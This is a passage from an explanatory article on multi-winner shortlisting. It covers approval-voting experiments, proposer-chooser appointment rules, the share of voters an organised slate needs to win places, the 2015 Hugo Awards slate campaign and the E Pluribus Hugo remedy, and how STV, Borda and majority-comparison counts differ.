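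In a second experiment, Scheuerman and colleagues paid 104 online workers a dollar each, plus a bonus of up to eight dollars that depended on who won. The workers voted in elections with one place and then in elections with either two or three, and sometimes one or three other ballots were still missing.

| Ballots cast | One place | Two places | Three places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected payoff | 25.6% | 38.4% | 49.6% |
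| Every option of positive value | 33.6% | 33.6% | 46.1% |
| Only the top few of these | 50.6% | 43.8% | 34.4% |

The rows overlap because a ballot that marks the top few may also have the highest expected payoff. Even with money at stake, most people did not find the best ballot when there were one or two places to fill.

Voters did worse when the best ballot looked odd, such as one that marked an option worth nothing to them. In one scenario, a win for D cost the voter a dollar, while wins for A, B and E paid 5, 10 and 25 cents and a win for C paid nothing. C, D and E had four votes each, and A and B had three. With three places and no missing ballots, marking A, B and E gives an expected loss of about 17 cents. Marking C as well reduces the loss to about 3 cents, because C then takes a place that D might have taken. Across all the three-place versions of this scenario, only 20% of ballots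 marked everything except D.

Participants also paid little attention to uncertainty. In the scenarios where one option was worth one cent, the number of missing ballots did not significantly affect how they voted, even where it changed the best strategy. The number of places did affect their votes, and with three places, 62% of ballots in these scenarios had exactly three marks. An organiser who announces "we will shortlist three" may therefore be setting an informal cap, much like the seven seats in Zurich.

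*Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting* (Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues, 2020) later used some of the same ballots to compare five ways of predicting how people would vote. The most successful assumes that a voter multiplies each option's value by how attainable it seems and marks every option whose product exceeds a personal threshold. It predicted 58% to 68% of ballots exactly, depending on the number of places, compared with 14% to 25% for the assumption that everyone votes optimally.

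The comparison gave the threshold model an advantage because the researchers fitted it to five of each person's ballots before predicting the sixth, while the simplest alternatives had no parameters to fit. Since people voted similarly each time, a model that repeated each person's usual ballot might have done well too.

These experiments make tactical voting look more important than it usually is. With three or four votes per option, a single ballot often decides the result, and participants know exactly what each option is worth to them. A voter among hundreds can rarely change the list. But truncation out of habit can matter even when the contest isn't close. If many people mark only their top three, the count loses information about broad support, even if nobody is trying to manipulate it.

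### When someone else makes the final choice

All the tactics above are for voters who care about every place on the list. If the shortlist is for a job, voters may care only about who gets it, and an outsider often makes that choice. Salvador Barberà and Danilo Coelho have studied such procedures in several papers, beginning with *On the rule of k names* (2004). A committee of proposers selects k names by vote, and a chooser appoints one of those candidates. Barberà and Coelho trace the practice to the sixth century, when the clergy and leading citizens in parts of Eastern Europe named three candidates and the archbishop picked the bishop.

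In a "v-rule of k names", the proposers draw up the list with an exact-v ballot, and k is the number of places, W. The table lists cases from *Balancing the Power to Appoint Officers* (Barberà and Coelho, 2012). To fill the whole list against any opposition, a united group must exceed roughly W/(W + v) of the proposers, the share shown in the last column.

| Post | Votes per proposer (v) | Names on the list (W) | Share needed for the whole list |
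|---|---|---|---|
| Rectors of Brazilian public universities | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| Chile's Supreme Court | 3 | 5 | 62.5% |
| Chile's courts of justice | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Irish bishops | 3 | 3 | 50% |

The president makes the choice for the Brazilian universities and, subject to the Senate's approval, for Chile's Supreme Court. According to the published version, *Balancing the power to appoint officers*, commissions also draw up lists of judges for several US states.

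Proposers who know the chooser's preferences have a reason to list candidates they don't want. Barberà and Coelho show this with one proposer, who ranks four candidates a, b, c, d, and a chooser, who ranks them c, b, a, d. If the list has two names, the proposer submits a and d, and the chooser picks a. Both rank d last, but d takes a place that would otherwise go to b or c, whom the chooser prefers to a. With three names, the proposer can no longer leave out both b and c, so the best option is to submit a, b and d, and the chooser picks b. With four names, the chooser gets c.

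In general, a single proposer gets their favourite among the chooser's top m - W + 1 candidates. This is as if the chooser first vetoed W - 1 candidates and the proposer then picked from the rest. If d had not stood, the two-name list would have led to b instead of a, so a candidate with no chance of appointment can change who wins by standing.

A longer list therefore moves power from the proposer to the chooser. Barberà and Coelho (2013), in *Balancing the Power to Appoint Officers*, measure this shift, assuming that the two people's rankings are random and independent. With m candidates and a list of W names, the appointee's average rank is (m + 1)/(m - W + 2) for the proposer and (m - W + 2)/2 for the chooser, where 1 is the best. With ten candidates and three names, these averages are 1.2 and 4.5. The list needs seven names to bring them close together, at 2.2 and 2.5. Real lists are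 much shorter, but most have many proposers, who disagree with one another and so have less control over the list.

### Eleven proposers and two possible winners

Disagreement among proposers makes the tactics much harder to follow. In an example from Barberà and Coelho, eleven proposers have one vote each and the top three of five candidates form the list. Ties go to the candidate who comes first in the order b, a, e, d, c.

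| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 proposer | b, a, e, d, c |
| 7 proposers | a, c, d, b, e |
| 3 proposers | c, a, e, d, b |
| The chooser | b, c, a, e, d |

Barberà and Coelho look for strong Nash equilibria, in which no group of proposers can jointly change its votes to get a result all its members prefer. They find that either c or a can win.

| Candidate | Votes when c wins | Votes when a wins |
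|---|---|---|
| a | **4** | **3** |
| b | 1 | 2 |
| c | **3** | 0 |
| d | 0 | **3** |
| e | **3** | **3** |

In the equilibrium where c wins, the three proposers who like c best vote for c. The seven would prefer a, but they cannot keep c off the list. That would take nine votes, three for each of three candidates other than b and c, and the seven have only eight even with b's lone supporter. If all seven voted for a, b would get the last place on the list with one vote, and the chooser would appoint b. The seven prefer c to b, so they cast four votes for a and three for e, their least favorite, to keep b off the list.

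In the equilibrium where a wins, the seven cast three votes for a, two for e, one for d and one for b. The vote for b acts as a threat because, with the vote of b's one genuine supporter, it leaves b just short of the list with two votes. If the three supporters of c all voted for c, then c would get onto the list, but d and e would lose votes and b would win the tie for the last place on it. The chooser would then appoint b, whom these three like least. They do better to vote for d and e, which keeps b off the list and gets them a, their second choice.

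In this equilibrium c gets no votes, although three proposers rank c first and the other seven who support a all rank c second. The vote totals are therefore a very poor measure of support. The example also requires the proposers to know one another's rankings and the chooser's, and to divide their votes precisely. Senior judges who have worked together for years might manage something like this, but a whole university would be unlikely to.

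### How votes and list length shift power

Barberà and Coelho show that when proposers form two camps with exactly opposite rankings, there is always one equilibrium winner, provided that the tie-break follows the ranking of one of the camps or of the chooser. In this case, the chooser is never worse off with a longer list or with fewer votes per proposer. Suppose 100 proposers split 60 to 40 and list three names. With three votes each, the majority can fill the list, so it gets its favourite among all candidates except the chooser's two least favourite. With one vote each, the majority is too small to fill the list, and the chooser gets their favourite.

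Either effect can reverse when opinions are more varied. Another example from Barberà and Coelho has three proposers and four candidates, and ties go to whichever tied candidate comes first in the order c, d, b, a.

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 proposer | b, d, c, a |
| 2 proposers | a, c, d, b |
| The chooser | b, a, c, d |

If the list has one name and each proposer has one vote, the two like-minded proposers appoint a, who is also the chooser's second choice. If the list has two names, the chooser can choose between them but ends up with c, whom they like less than a. The two proposers can no longer safely vote for a, because the third proposer would get b onto the list and the chooser would appoint b, the two proposers' last choice. So one of them votes for c and the other for d. These two candidates win the tie with b, and the chooser picks c.

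Giving each proposer two votes helps the chooser here. The two like-minded proposers can now fill the list with a and d, which keeps b off it, and the chooser appoints a. The extra votes give the majority more control, but they also mean it no longer has to abandon a candidate whom the chooser likes.

These settings make no difference when a clear majority of the proposers prefer the chooser's favourite to every other candidate, since that candidate then wins for any v and W. Otherwise the effect depends on who prefers whom, and in the published version Barberà and Coelho do not expect a full general account of the equilibria. In *On the advantages and disadvantages of being the first mover*, Barberà and Coelho (2018) also find that two parties cannot always agree in advance on who proposes and who chooses.

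## Can an organised group take the whole shortlist?

A person voting tactically alone rarely changes the shortlist, but a group can change it by agreeing on a slate, a list of options that it asks its members to mark. The members don't need to predict the result or even know the options. The group's required size depends on how many votes each person has and how well everyone else coordinates.

### How large a united group must be

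Suppose g of the n voters belong to the group, and each voter has v votes for W places, with v no larger than W. To be sure of one place, the group gives one option all g of its members' votes. The other n - g voters can keep that option off the list only by getting W options of their own ahead of it. They have v(n - g) votes, so if they spread them evenly, each of their options gets v(n - g)/W. The group's option is safe if

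g > v(n - g)/W, or equivalently g/n > v/(v + W)

To take every place, the group must get W options past its strongest rival. It has vg votes, which come to vg/W for each option on the slate. The other voters do best by all marking the same option, which then has n - g votes. The group takes the whole list if

vg/W > n - g, or equivalently g/n > W/(v + W)

The two thresholds always add up to one, because a group can be sure of every place only if the remaining voters are too few to be sure of any. For a list of five, a group needs more than these shares:

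| Votes per person | To be sure of one place | To be sure of all five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% |

Unlimited approval behaves like the last row, because nobody can mark an option twice and a group that wants to fill five places has no use for a sixth mark. If 51 of 100 voters mark only the same five options, each of those gets at least 51 votes and no other option can get more than 49. Menefee, Blacksher and colleagues (1988) made this point in *Dillard v. Crenshaw County Plaintiffs' Post-Trial Brief* against local elections in Alabama where voters had as many votes as there were seats. Just over half the voters could win every seat by putting up one candidate per seat and voting for all of them.

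The brief belonged to a series of lawsuits in which black voters challenged such elections, and limited voting was one of the remedies. Engstrom (2010), in *Cumulative and Limited Voting*, explains how American courts use the one-place threshold to judge whether a minority has a realistic chance of winning a seat. In two Alabama towns with five-member councils, the federal judge, Thompson (1988), in *Dillard v. Town of Cuba*, approved settlements on this basis. Cuba's voters got one vote each. About 15% of the town's residents were black, which the judge considered close enough to the threshold of 16.7%. Waldo's voters got two votes each, and its black residents, at 38%, exceeded the 33.3% that guarantees two seats. (To deny a group its second seat, the other voters need to get only four candidates ahead, so the formula becomes 2/(2 + 4).)

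A group below the threshold can still win, because the formula assumes the worst. It assumes that the other voters use every vote, give none to the group's candidate, and divide their votes evenly among exactly W candidates. Engstrom finds it hard to imagine an election in which all of this happens. In Olton, Texas, in 1995, Latino voters elected their candidate to one of two council seats with 22% of the turnout, although the threshold was 33%. The other voters had given too many of their votes to one candidate. (Olton used cumulative voting, in which a voter can give several votes to the same candidate. It has the same threshold as a single vote.)

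Taking every place under a cap also requires more organisation than the formula shows. When v is smaller than W, no member can vote for the whole slate, so the organisers have to divide the members into teams. Suppose 120 people fill five places with three votes each, and the group has 80 members. It splits them into five teams of 16 and gives each team a different set of three options from the slate, so that three teams vote for each option. Each option on the slate then gets 48 votes, while the 40 outsiders cannot give any other option more than 40.

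If the group has only 70 members, the same plan gives each option 42 votes. The 50 outsiders can all mark the same three options and take three of the five places, leaving the majority with two. If the 70 had all marked the same three of their own options, they would have secured three places.

Well-organised parties have divided their votes this way on a large scale. In Birmingham in 1880, each elector had two votes for three seats in Parliament. The Liberals, whose local organisation told supporters which candidates to vote for, won all three seats with about 68% of the votes, above the 60% threshold for a sweep.

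### Scattered opponents lower the bar

The thresholds assume that a group's opponents coordinate as well as it does, but people nominating from a large pool usually don't coordinate at all. Quinn and Schneier (2016), in *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs*, give an example with 1,000 voters and five places. 800 voters share a taste for one kind of work but choose independently. They make about 2,400 nominations, spread over 20 works, which get between 80 and 160 each. The other 200 all name the same five works, which get 200 nominations each and take every place, although 80% of the voters wanted none of them.

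Under unlimited approval, a group that votes for the same slate fills the shortlist if it has more members than the most popular other option has approvals. In this example, 161 members would have been enough, or about 17% of all voters including the group. The 50% threshold applies only when all the voters outside the group approve at least one option in common.

A cap on votes gives only limited protection against an organised group. Suppose everyone has three votes and the 800 other voters use all of theirs. The 200 organised voters can no longer mark five works each, but they still take three places by marking the same three. Lowering the cap to one vote gives no further protection, because it cuts both groups' votes in the same proportion. The 800 now cast 800 votes instead of 2,400, so if the pattern stays the same, their most popular work gets about 53. The 200 can split into three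 teams and give each of three works about 67, which still wins them three places.

Rival slates can divide the opposition too. FairVote's *Fewer Votes Than Seats in a Multi-Seat Election* gives an example with nine seats and six votes per person. Three slates have 40%, 32.5% and 27.5% of the vote. The first wins six seats, the second three and the third none. By the formula, a group with 40% is not quite guaranteed even one seat, but here it wins two-thirds of the seats because the other 60% is split between two slates.

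Quinn and Schneier add that a slate can attract votes from people who haven't read any of the nominated works but share the views of whoever drew it up.

### The 2015 Hugo Awards

The Hugo Awards, which date from 1953, honour the year's best science fiction. Members of Worldcon, an annual convention, vote in two rounds. In the first, each member names up to five works per category, and at the time the five works with the most nominations became finalists. In the second, members choose a winner by instant runoff, with "No Award" as an option. Jo Walton, who wrote a history of the awards, told Quinn and Schneier that she had found no slates, or even allegations of slates, between 1953 and 2014.

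The campaign that ended this began in 2013, when the novelist Larry Correia encouraged readers of his blog to register and vote. His supporters became known as the Sad Puppies. In 2014 they published a slate, and a few of its works reached the final ballot, but none won. In 2015 Brad Torgersen published a new Sad Puppies slate, and Theodore Beale, who writes as Vox Day, published an overlapping one for a group he called the Rabid Puppies. Quinn and Schneier say the Sad Puppies chose works mainly for philosophical reasons, whereas many long-standing Hugo voters thought only quality should count.

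In seven of 17 categories, works from one or both slates took all five of the original finalist places. In six others, every eligible work from the slates got a place, and other works became finalists only because the slates had named fewer than five. The remaining four categories each had at least five eligible slate candidates, and only five works from outside the slates got places across those four. Administrators later ruled some finalists ineligible and some authors withdrew, so two of the seven categories that the slates had filled ended up with a finalist from outside them.

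The ballots for best novelette show how a minority managed this. Of 1,044 voters, about 300 nominated more slate works than other works, and half of those nominated only slate works. Hardly any of the other voters named a slate work, but their nominations were so scattered that only 24% named any of the five most popular works from outside the slates.

The slates had much less success in the second round. Many voters ranked No Award, the option to give no prize, above every slate finalist, and it won five categories, as many as in the awards' entire previous history. Works from outside the slates won 11. The only slate finalist to win was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which had so many nominations that it would almost certainly have been a finalist anyway. The final vote kept the slates from determining the winners, but it couldn't bring back the works they had displaced.

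### E Pluribus Hugo, step by step

Within weeks, fans on the blog *Making Light* were discussing new ways to count nominations. They wanted to keep the simple ballot, and rejected ranked rules such as STV partly because nobody can read everything eligible in a year. They also worried that a plain split vote would encourage people to name only one work. Their solution, E Pluribus Hugo, uses split votes to choose which works to compare and ordinary nominations to decide which of them to eliminate.

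1. Each ballot has one point, which it divides equally among the works on it that are still in the running.
2. The administrators find the two works with the fewest points.
3. They remove whichever of the two has fewer nominations. If the nominations are tied, the one with fewer points goes.
4. They divide each ballot's point again among its remaining works, and repeat the process until only the finalists are left.

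Applied to the approval ballots in the worked example, with three places, the count takes three rounds.

| Round | Two lowest point totals | Approval scores | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A3 (9.0), B2 (10.5) | 27, 21 | B2 |
| 2 | A3 (9.0), A2 (14.3) | 27, 43 | A3 |
| 3 | A2 (18.8), A1 (22.8) | 43, 51 | A2 |

This leaves A1, B1 and C, the same shortlist that unlimited approval produces. B2 has more points than A3 in the first round, but goes out because fewer people marked it. Its 21 supporters had also marked B1, which now gets the whole point from each of them.

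Sasquan's *E Pluribus Hugo*, a presentation for the 2015 Worldcon, works through a count of simulated nominations for best novel, including 200 slate ballots. The slate's five novels win every place under the old count. Under the new one, no slate novel is among the lowest two until round 16, when one with 39.2 points and 196 nominations easily survives against a novel with 38.4 points and 69 nominations. In the next round, the lowest two are both slate novels, with 196 and 197 nominations, so one of them is eliminated. This keeps happening until only one slate novel is left. The other four places go to the most popular of the remaining novels.

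Slate works eliminate each other because they share the same supporters. 200 identical ballots give the slate a total of 200 points, however many works it has. Each work has 40 points when five are left and 100 when two are left. Other works gain points as their supporters' less popular choices are eliminated.

A slate can therefore take all five places if it has more than 5T members, where T is the number of nominations for the most popular other work. Each of the slate's five works then has more than T points, and no other work can ever have more than T. The other works stay at the bottom and are eliminated one by one, the last of them because it has fewer nominations than the slate work it is compared with. The old count required just over T members, so the new count requires about five times as many. In the example with 800 independent voters, the number rises from 161 to 801.

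A minority could sweep a category under the new rule, although Sasquan's presentation claims that only a majority could. If the other 800 voters scattered their nominations so widely that no work got more than 100, 501 slate voters, 39% of the total, would take every place.

The new count also gives voters much less reason to cast a bullet vote than a plain split vote does. Suppose a voter's favourite is in sixth place. Naming nothing else gives it at most another four-fifths of a point. If enough voters did this, the favourite might rise to fifth in points, but it would still be compared with one of its closest rivals and would have no more nominations than before. It would have to reach fourth to avoid the comparison.

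A slate also gains little by dividing its votes. Quinn and Schneier prove that if a slate's voters have no choices in common with the other voters, the best possible division wins at most one more place than having every member name the whole slate. To win that extra place, the organisers would need to know their rivals' points and nominations quite precisely.

### How much it would have changed in 2015

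Quinn and Schneier recounted the 2015 ballots, leaving out one category because voters had written its titles in too many different ways. The new count would have produced one fewer slate finalist in six categories and two fewer in two others. Every category would have had at least one finalist from outside the slates. Plain vote splitting would have removed three more slate finalists if people had voted the same way.

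They also added imaginary slates to the real ballots from 2014, when slate voting was still rare. The table shows the average share of all voters, over six categories, that a slate needed to reliably win three, four or five of the five places. In the first three rows, every slate voter names the same five works. In the last three, slate voters behave like the real ones in 2015, some of whom named only part of the slate or added other works. The last column is for a variant described below.

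| Slate voters | Places won | Old count | E Pluribus Hugo | Stronger variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical ballots | 3 | 10.5% | 26% | 35% |
| | 4 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 49% |
| | 5 | 19% | 54% | 66% |
| Realistic ballots | 3 | 14% | 27.5% | 36% |
| | 4 | 17% | 38% | 49% |
| | 5 | 39% | 69.5% | over 70% |

The figures for a sweep with identical ballots fit the factor of five. A slate with 19% of the voters has 19 members for every 81 outsiders. Five times as many members would be 95 for every 81 outsiders, which is 95 of 176 voters, or 54%.

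An early summary of the recount disappointed some people. Templeton (2016), in *Fears confirmed on failure of fix to Hugo awards*, had predicted from his own models that slates would still take three or four places in most categories. He called that outcome "a failure almost as bad as the sweeps". He argued that rule changes always "fight the last war" because they take two years to come into force, while slate organisers can adapt at once.

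*Analyzing EPH* reported the results, and Schneier conceded there that the improvement seemed small. He explained that the slates had been very strong in 2015. In the novelette category, they would still have taken four of the five places under the new count. By the end of that count, about 300 slate supporters were competing with only about 180 other voters who had named any of the leading alternatives. The remaining non-slate voters had nominated only works with no chance of making the shortlist. Schneier concluded that a slate would lose about one place under the new count, and that any further improvement required more nominations from other people.

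Quinn and Schneier estimated that it would have taken about 600 more nominations to put a second novelette from outside the slates on the shortlist, if the extra nominations followed the same pattern as the existing ones. About 200 additional voters could have supplied them, or the existing voters could have named an average of 4.0 works each instead of 3.2. Fourteen carefully placed nominations would also have been enough, but that would have meant organising a rival slate.

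The stronger variant in the table uses smaller fractions, which come from the mathematician André Sainte-Laguë. A ballot with two surviving works gives each a third of a point instead of a half, and one with five gives each a ninth instead of a fifth. In the 2015 recount, this variant removed another seven slate finalists, and all but one category had at least two finalists from outside the slates. Its drawback is that voters have a slightly stronger incentive to name fewer works.

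Templeton and Schneier agreed about the numbers but judged them by different standards. E Pluribus Hugo is meant to give a group roughly its proportional share of the list. Templeton saw the nominations as a survey of independent opinions, so he considered even one place won by collusion a failure. No count based only on the ballots can fully meet that standard, because 200 people who follow a slate hand in the same ballots as 200 people who love the same five books. If every group of voters deserves its share, E Pluribus Hugo largely succeeded.

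Templeton suggested lengthening the list when a slate appears. A formula would identify works that appear together on far more ballots than chance would predict, and the administrators would add places until the list included five works from outside the suspected slate. A mistake would do little harm, since it would only add a finalist. But he admitted that a disciplined slate could evade the test. If 240 people want to list three works, they can split into three groups of 80 that each name a different one, so that no two of the works appear on the same ballot. He thought it might be better to let administrators add places at their discretion, or to publish ten or more nominees in order of support and let voters decide which to take seriously.

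Readers of Schneier's post discussed another approach, in which members would vote on a longlist of 15 works before the final round and could reject those they thought illegitimate. One reader objected to giving anyone the power to remove works as discreditable, because in the 1950s people might have used it against a book with a non-white protagonist. Another answered that it was better to trust a majority of the members than to let a slate with 10% of the vote take places.

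The 2015 business meeting passed E Pluribus Hugo by 186 votes to 62, but rule changes need approval at two successive Worldcons. The old count still applied in 2016, so Beale's slate took most of the finalist places again. Members ratified the new count that summer, along with an increase from five finalists to six, and administrators have used it since 2017.

No slate swept a category in 2017, which is encouraging but weak evidence, because the Puppy campaigns had shrunk by then and a list of six is harder for a slate to fill. No comparable campaign ran from 2018 to 2021, so the nomination data from those years are more useful for studying the length of the list than its resistance to slates. The recount and the simulations are still the best evidence that the count works against a large slate.

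### When a cap represents more voters

In an open call for nominations, the danger is that an organised minority could take the whole shortlist because the majority's votes are scattered. In a works council or a party convention, every faction may have a slate, and the largest can take every place. Limiting the number of votes each person can cast clearly helps in that case.

Venema-Los and colleagues prove this for elections in which each voter approves all the candidates of one party and nobody else's. They assume that each party tells all its supporters to vote for the same v candidates, and that the largest party has at least W candidates. Under unlimited approval, the largest party takes every place. With v votes each, it takes v places, the second party takes the next v, and so on until the list is full. The list therefore reaches r parties, where r is W/v rounded up (or the number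 of parties, if that is smaller). If n_i is the number of voters who support the i-th largest party, the number of additional voters with someone they approve on the list is

n_2 + n_3 + … + n_r

This is always positive if there are at least two parties and v is smaller than W.

Suppose 100 employees elect a council of eight, and parties P, Q and R have 45, 35 and 20 supporters.

| Votes per person | Places for P, Q and R | Employees represented |
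|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 8, 0, 0 | 45 |
| 5 | 5, 3, 0 | 80 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 100 |

A cap of three votes works well here, but a lower one is not always better. If each voter had one vote and followed the same kind of instructions, only three candidates would get any votes, and a tie-break would fill the other five places.

The result also depends on each party giving all its supporters the same instructions. Venema-Los and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be in a party's interest. With three votes per person, P could divide its supporters into five teams and give each of five candidates 27 votes. R's candidates would have 20 each, so P would take five places, Q three and R none. The number of employees represented would fall from 100 to 80.

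The result under a cap also depends little on how large the parties are. If P had 80 supporters, Q 15 and R five, the same instructions would again produce three, three and two places. P would gain by abandoning the instructions, because 80% is above the 73% that guarantees all eight places. At least one company caps votes at one more than half the number of places, which would be five for a council of eight. By Venema-Los and colleagues' formula, this cap lowers the list's proportionality score whenever the largest party has more than about 4.2 times as many supporters as the second largest.

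A party that gives no instructions can do much worse. In another of their examples, nine people with two votes each fill four places. The larger party has five supporters, no two of whom choose the same candidate, so ten candidates get one vote each. The smaller party has four supporters. Two vote for a and b, and the other two for c and d. These four candidates get two votes each and take every place, although most of the voters approve of none of them. Under unlimited approval, the larger party's supporters would have marked all ten of their candidates and won every place without coordinating.

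## How do ranked ballots compare for narrowing a large pool?

A group's supporters can scatter their votes and win nothing if they vote without instructions, even if they are the majority. Ranked ballots reduce this risk because a vote for an option with no chance can move to the voter's next choice. How much the later choices matter depends on the counting method. Four common methods produce four different shortlists from the 100 rankings in the worked example.

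### Counting by elimination

Instant runoff normally picks one winner. To get a shortlist of three, the organiser can stop the count when three options remain.

| Option | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 27 | 27 | 35 | **51** |
| A2 | 16 | 16 | 16 | – |
| A3 | 0 | – | – | – |
| B1 | 28 | 28 | 28 | **28** |
| B2 | 21 | 21 | 21 | **21** |
| C | 8 | 8 | – | – |

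A3 goes out first, and no votes move because nobody ranks it first. C goes out next, and its eight votes pass to A1. Then A2 goes out, and its 16 votes also pass to A1. That leaves A1, B1 and B2.

STV adds a quota, and an option that reaches it gets a place. *Monotonicity Anomalies in Scottish Local Government Elections* (McCune and Graham-Squire, 2023) describes the quota that Scottish councils use, which is the number of voters divided by one more than the number of places, rounded down, plus one. For 100 voters and three places, the quota is 26, which at most three options can reach.

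| Option | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **27** | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| A2 | 16 | 17 | 17 | 25 | **48** |
| A3 | 0 | 0 | – | – | – |
| B1 | **28** | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| B2 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 23 | – |
| C | 8 | 10 | 10 | – | – |

B1 and A1 win places at once and pass on only the votes they do not need. B1 has two spare votes, so each of its 28 ballots transfers a fourteenth of a vote to C. A1's one spare vote goes to A2. After A3 is eliminated, C is last with ten votes and is eliminated too. Eight of these votes would go to A1, but it already has a place, so they go to A2. The other two go to B2. A2 leads B2 by 25 to 23 and takes the final place.

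Both counts remove C because only eight people rank it first, and the 28 who rank it second have B1 first. B1 is never eliminated, so instant runoff never counts those second choices, and STV gives them a combined weight of only two votes. Removing C could also change the final winner. A1 beats every other option on either shortlist in a head-to-head vote, but 57 of the 100 voters prefer C to A1. The example was invented to produce this result, so it doesn't show how often elimination removes a widely liked option.

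### Counting every rank

The Borda count uses the whole ranking. With six options, a first place is worth five points and a last place none. A method based on majority comparisons depends only on which option in each pair more voters prefer. One table can show both the pairwise counts and the Borda scores. Each cell gives the number of voters who prefer the row's option to the column's option, and each row adds up to its option's Borda score.

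| | C | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | A3 | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | – | 57 | 57 | 51 | 79 | 73 | **317** |
| A1 | 43 | – | 84 | 51 | 51 | 100 | **329** |
| A2 | 43 | 16 | – | 51 | 51 | 100 | 261 |
| B1 | 49 | 49 | 49 | – | 79 | 57 | **283** |
| B2 | 21 | 49 | 49 | 21 | – | 57 | 197 |
| A3 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 43 | 43 | – | 113 |

The Borda list is A1, C and B1. C wins all five of its one-to-one comparisons, A1 wins four and A2 wins three, so the majority-stable list is C, A1 and A2. Ranking options by number of wins this way is called Copeland's method.

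The two counts give different results for B1 and A2. A2 beats B1 by 51 to 49, but the Borda count also includes the size of each win or loss, and A2 loses to A1 by 84 to 16. A Borda lead can also depend on which other options are in the pool. A1 leads C by 12 points only because A3 is included. Everybody prefers A1 to A3, so A1 gets 100 points from that comparison, while C gets 73 from its own comparison with A3. Without A3, C would lead A1 by 244 to 229. A group can therefore help its favourite in a Borda count by entering weaker versions of it, but this cannot change the majority result between any two existing options.

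These four lists are the same four that the unranked ballots produced earlier. Instant runoff gives the same list as one vote per person, STV the same as two votes, Borda the same as unlimited approval, and majority comparison the same as exactly three votes. The match is a coincidence of this example, but "ranked voting" is not a single alternative to marking options, because the choice of how to count the rankings can change a shortlist as much as the choice between one vote and three.

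### What each count protects

STV protects groups in proportion to their size. With W places, a group of more than 1/(W + 1) of the voters is sure of one if its members rank the same set of options above all others, in any order. Raftery, Ševčíková and Silverman (2021), in *The vote Package*, give an example from the Royal Statistical Society in the early 1980s. Members could vote for up to six people to fill six council seats, and usually only six official nominees stood. One year a seventh candidate with a different platform got votes from about a quarter of the voters but lost because the other three-quarters voted for the official list. The society switched to STV, and the same candidate won a seat at the next election.

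To get this guarantee, the group must rank consistently, but it does not have to divide its votes among its candidates as a party must under limited voting. In the worked example, 49 voters put B1, B2 and C in their top three places. That is enough for one quota of 26 but not two, so they are guaranteed only one place.

When ranked ballots are counted by elimination, an option can lose its place because some voters ranked it higher, since the change may alter which rival is eliminated first. McCune and Graham-Squire searched the ballots of 1,079 Scottish council elections for this anomaly and three related ones, such as a losing candidate who would have won if there were fewer seats. They found at least one anomaly in 62 elections. That is rare enough to tolerate in most settings, though a losing candidate may find the result hard to accept.

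Majority comparisons protect options that most voters prefer to their rivals, but they can leave a minority with no influence on the result. *The Condorcet Principle for Multiwinner Elections* (Aziz, Elkind and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with 1,000 voters, 20 candidates and ten places. If 501 voters rank the candidates from 1 to 20 and the other 499 rank them from 20 to 1, the only majority-stable list consists of candidates 1 to 10, the ten that the 499 like least.

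Aziz and colleagues nevertheless recommend majority-stable lists for shortlisting, where each option should be chosen on its own merits. For representation they propose a different test, local stability. A list fails this test if more than n/(W + 1) voters all prefer the same unlisted option to everything on the list. In the worked example, the majority-stable list fails badly, because 49 voters prefer B1 to all of C, A1 and A2. The other three lists pass, even the instant-runoff list, where only eight voters prefer C to all of A1, B1 and B2. An option can beat each listed option with a different majority even when few voters prefer it to all of them.

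The Borda count, like unlimited approval, favours options with broad support. It does not guarantee minorities representation and may leave the Condorcet winner off the shortlist, but it gives credit to options that many people rank second or third, whatever they rank first.

### Simulated electorates

In the simulations by Elkind and colleagues described earlier, which placed voters and candidates on a plane, STV's winners were distributed much like the voters. When voters and candidates clustered around one centre, the variance in the number of winners per quarter was 1.2 for STV, compared with 3.3 when each voter had a single vote and 18.7 when each had 20. The Borda count chose a tight group in the centre. Its variance was 4.7, but Elkind and colleagues call this a false alarm because small random shifts move such a group into one quarter or another.

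They recommend STV for parliaments and Borda for shortlists. They favour Borda for shortlists largely because they define a good shortlist as one made up of similar candidates. For an organiser who wants finalists with different strengths, the same results are a reason to avoid Borda.

Being in the centre does not help as much when voters mark a fixed number of favourites. In *Bloc Voting on Single Peaked Preferences*, Calver, Pallan and colleagues (2026) study elections in which each voter has as many votes as there are places. Candidates are ordered from left to right, and voters like candidates less the further they are to either side of their favourite. One example has 61 voters and two places.

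| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 20 | B, A, C, D, E |
| 10 | C, B, A, D, E |
| 11 | C, D, E, B, A |
| 20 | D, E, C, B, A |

D and B win with 31 and 30 votes. C gets 21, even though voters prefer C to each of them by 41 to 20. This is a *centre squeeze*, in which rivals on both sides take votes from a candidate in the middle.

Calver and colleagues prove that the winners always form a majority-stable list when there are places for at least half the candidates. With fewer places, the result depends heavily on the electorate. When they simulated elections with seven candidates, two places and voters clustered around two opposite positions, both winners came from the same end of the spectrum roughly half the time. Shortlists from large pools nearly always have places for far fewer than half the options, so the theorem seldom applies to them.

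*What Voting Rules Actually Do* (Caiata, Armstrong and Larson, 2025) compared more rules in a wider range of simulated electorates, each with 50 voters. The table gives its results for seven options, averaged over list lengths from one to six. The first column of figures shows the share of elections in which a majority-stable list existed but the rule did not choose one. The second shows the share in which at least n/W voters preferred the same unlisted option to every option on the list, which is a slightly weaker form of the local-stability test.

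| Rule | Missed a majority-stable list | Failed the group test |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | 12.5% | 5.6% |
| W votes each | 25.4% | 10.6% |
| E Pluribus Hugo | 27.0% | 9.6% |
| STV | 44.2% | 0.1% |
| Single vote | 61.9% | 1.2% |
| Random list | 84.5% | 41.9% |

STV almost never left a large group with a shared grievance, but it failed to select a majority-stable list, when one existed, more than three times as often as Borda. No simulated voters decided for themselves how many options to approve. Under E Pluribus Hugo, each voter marked exactly W options, so that row also describes an artificial version of the rule.

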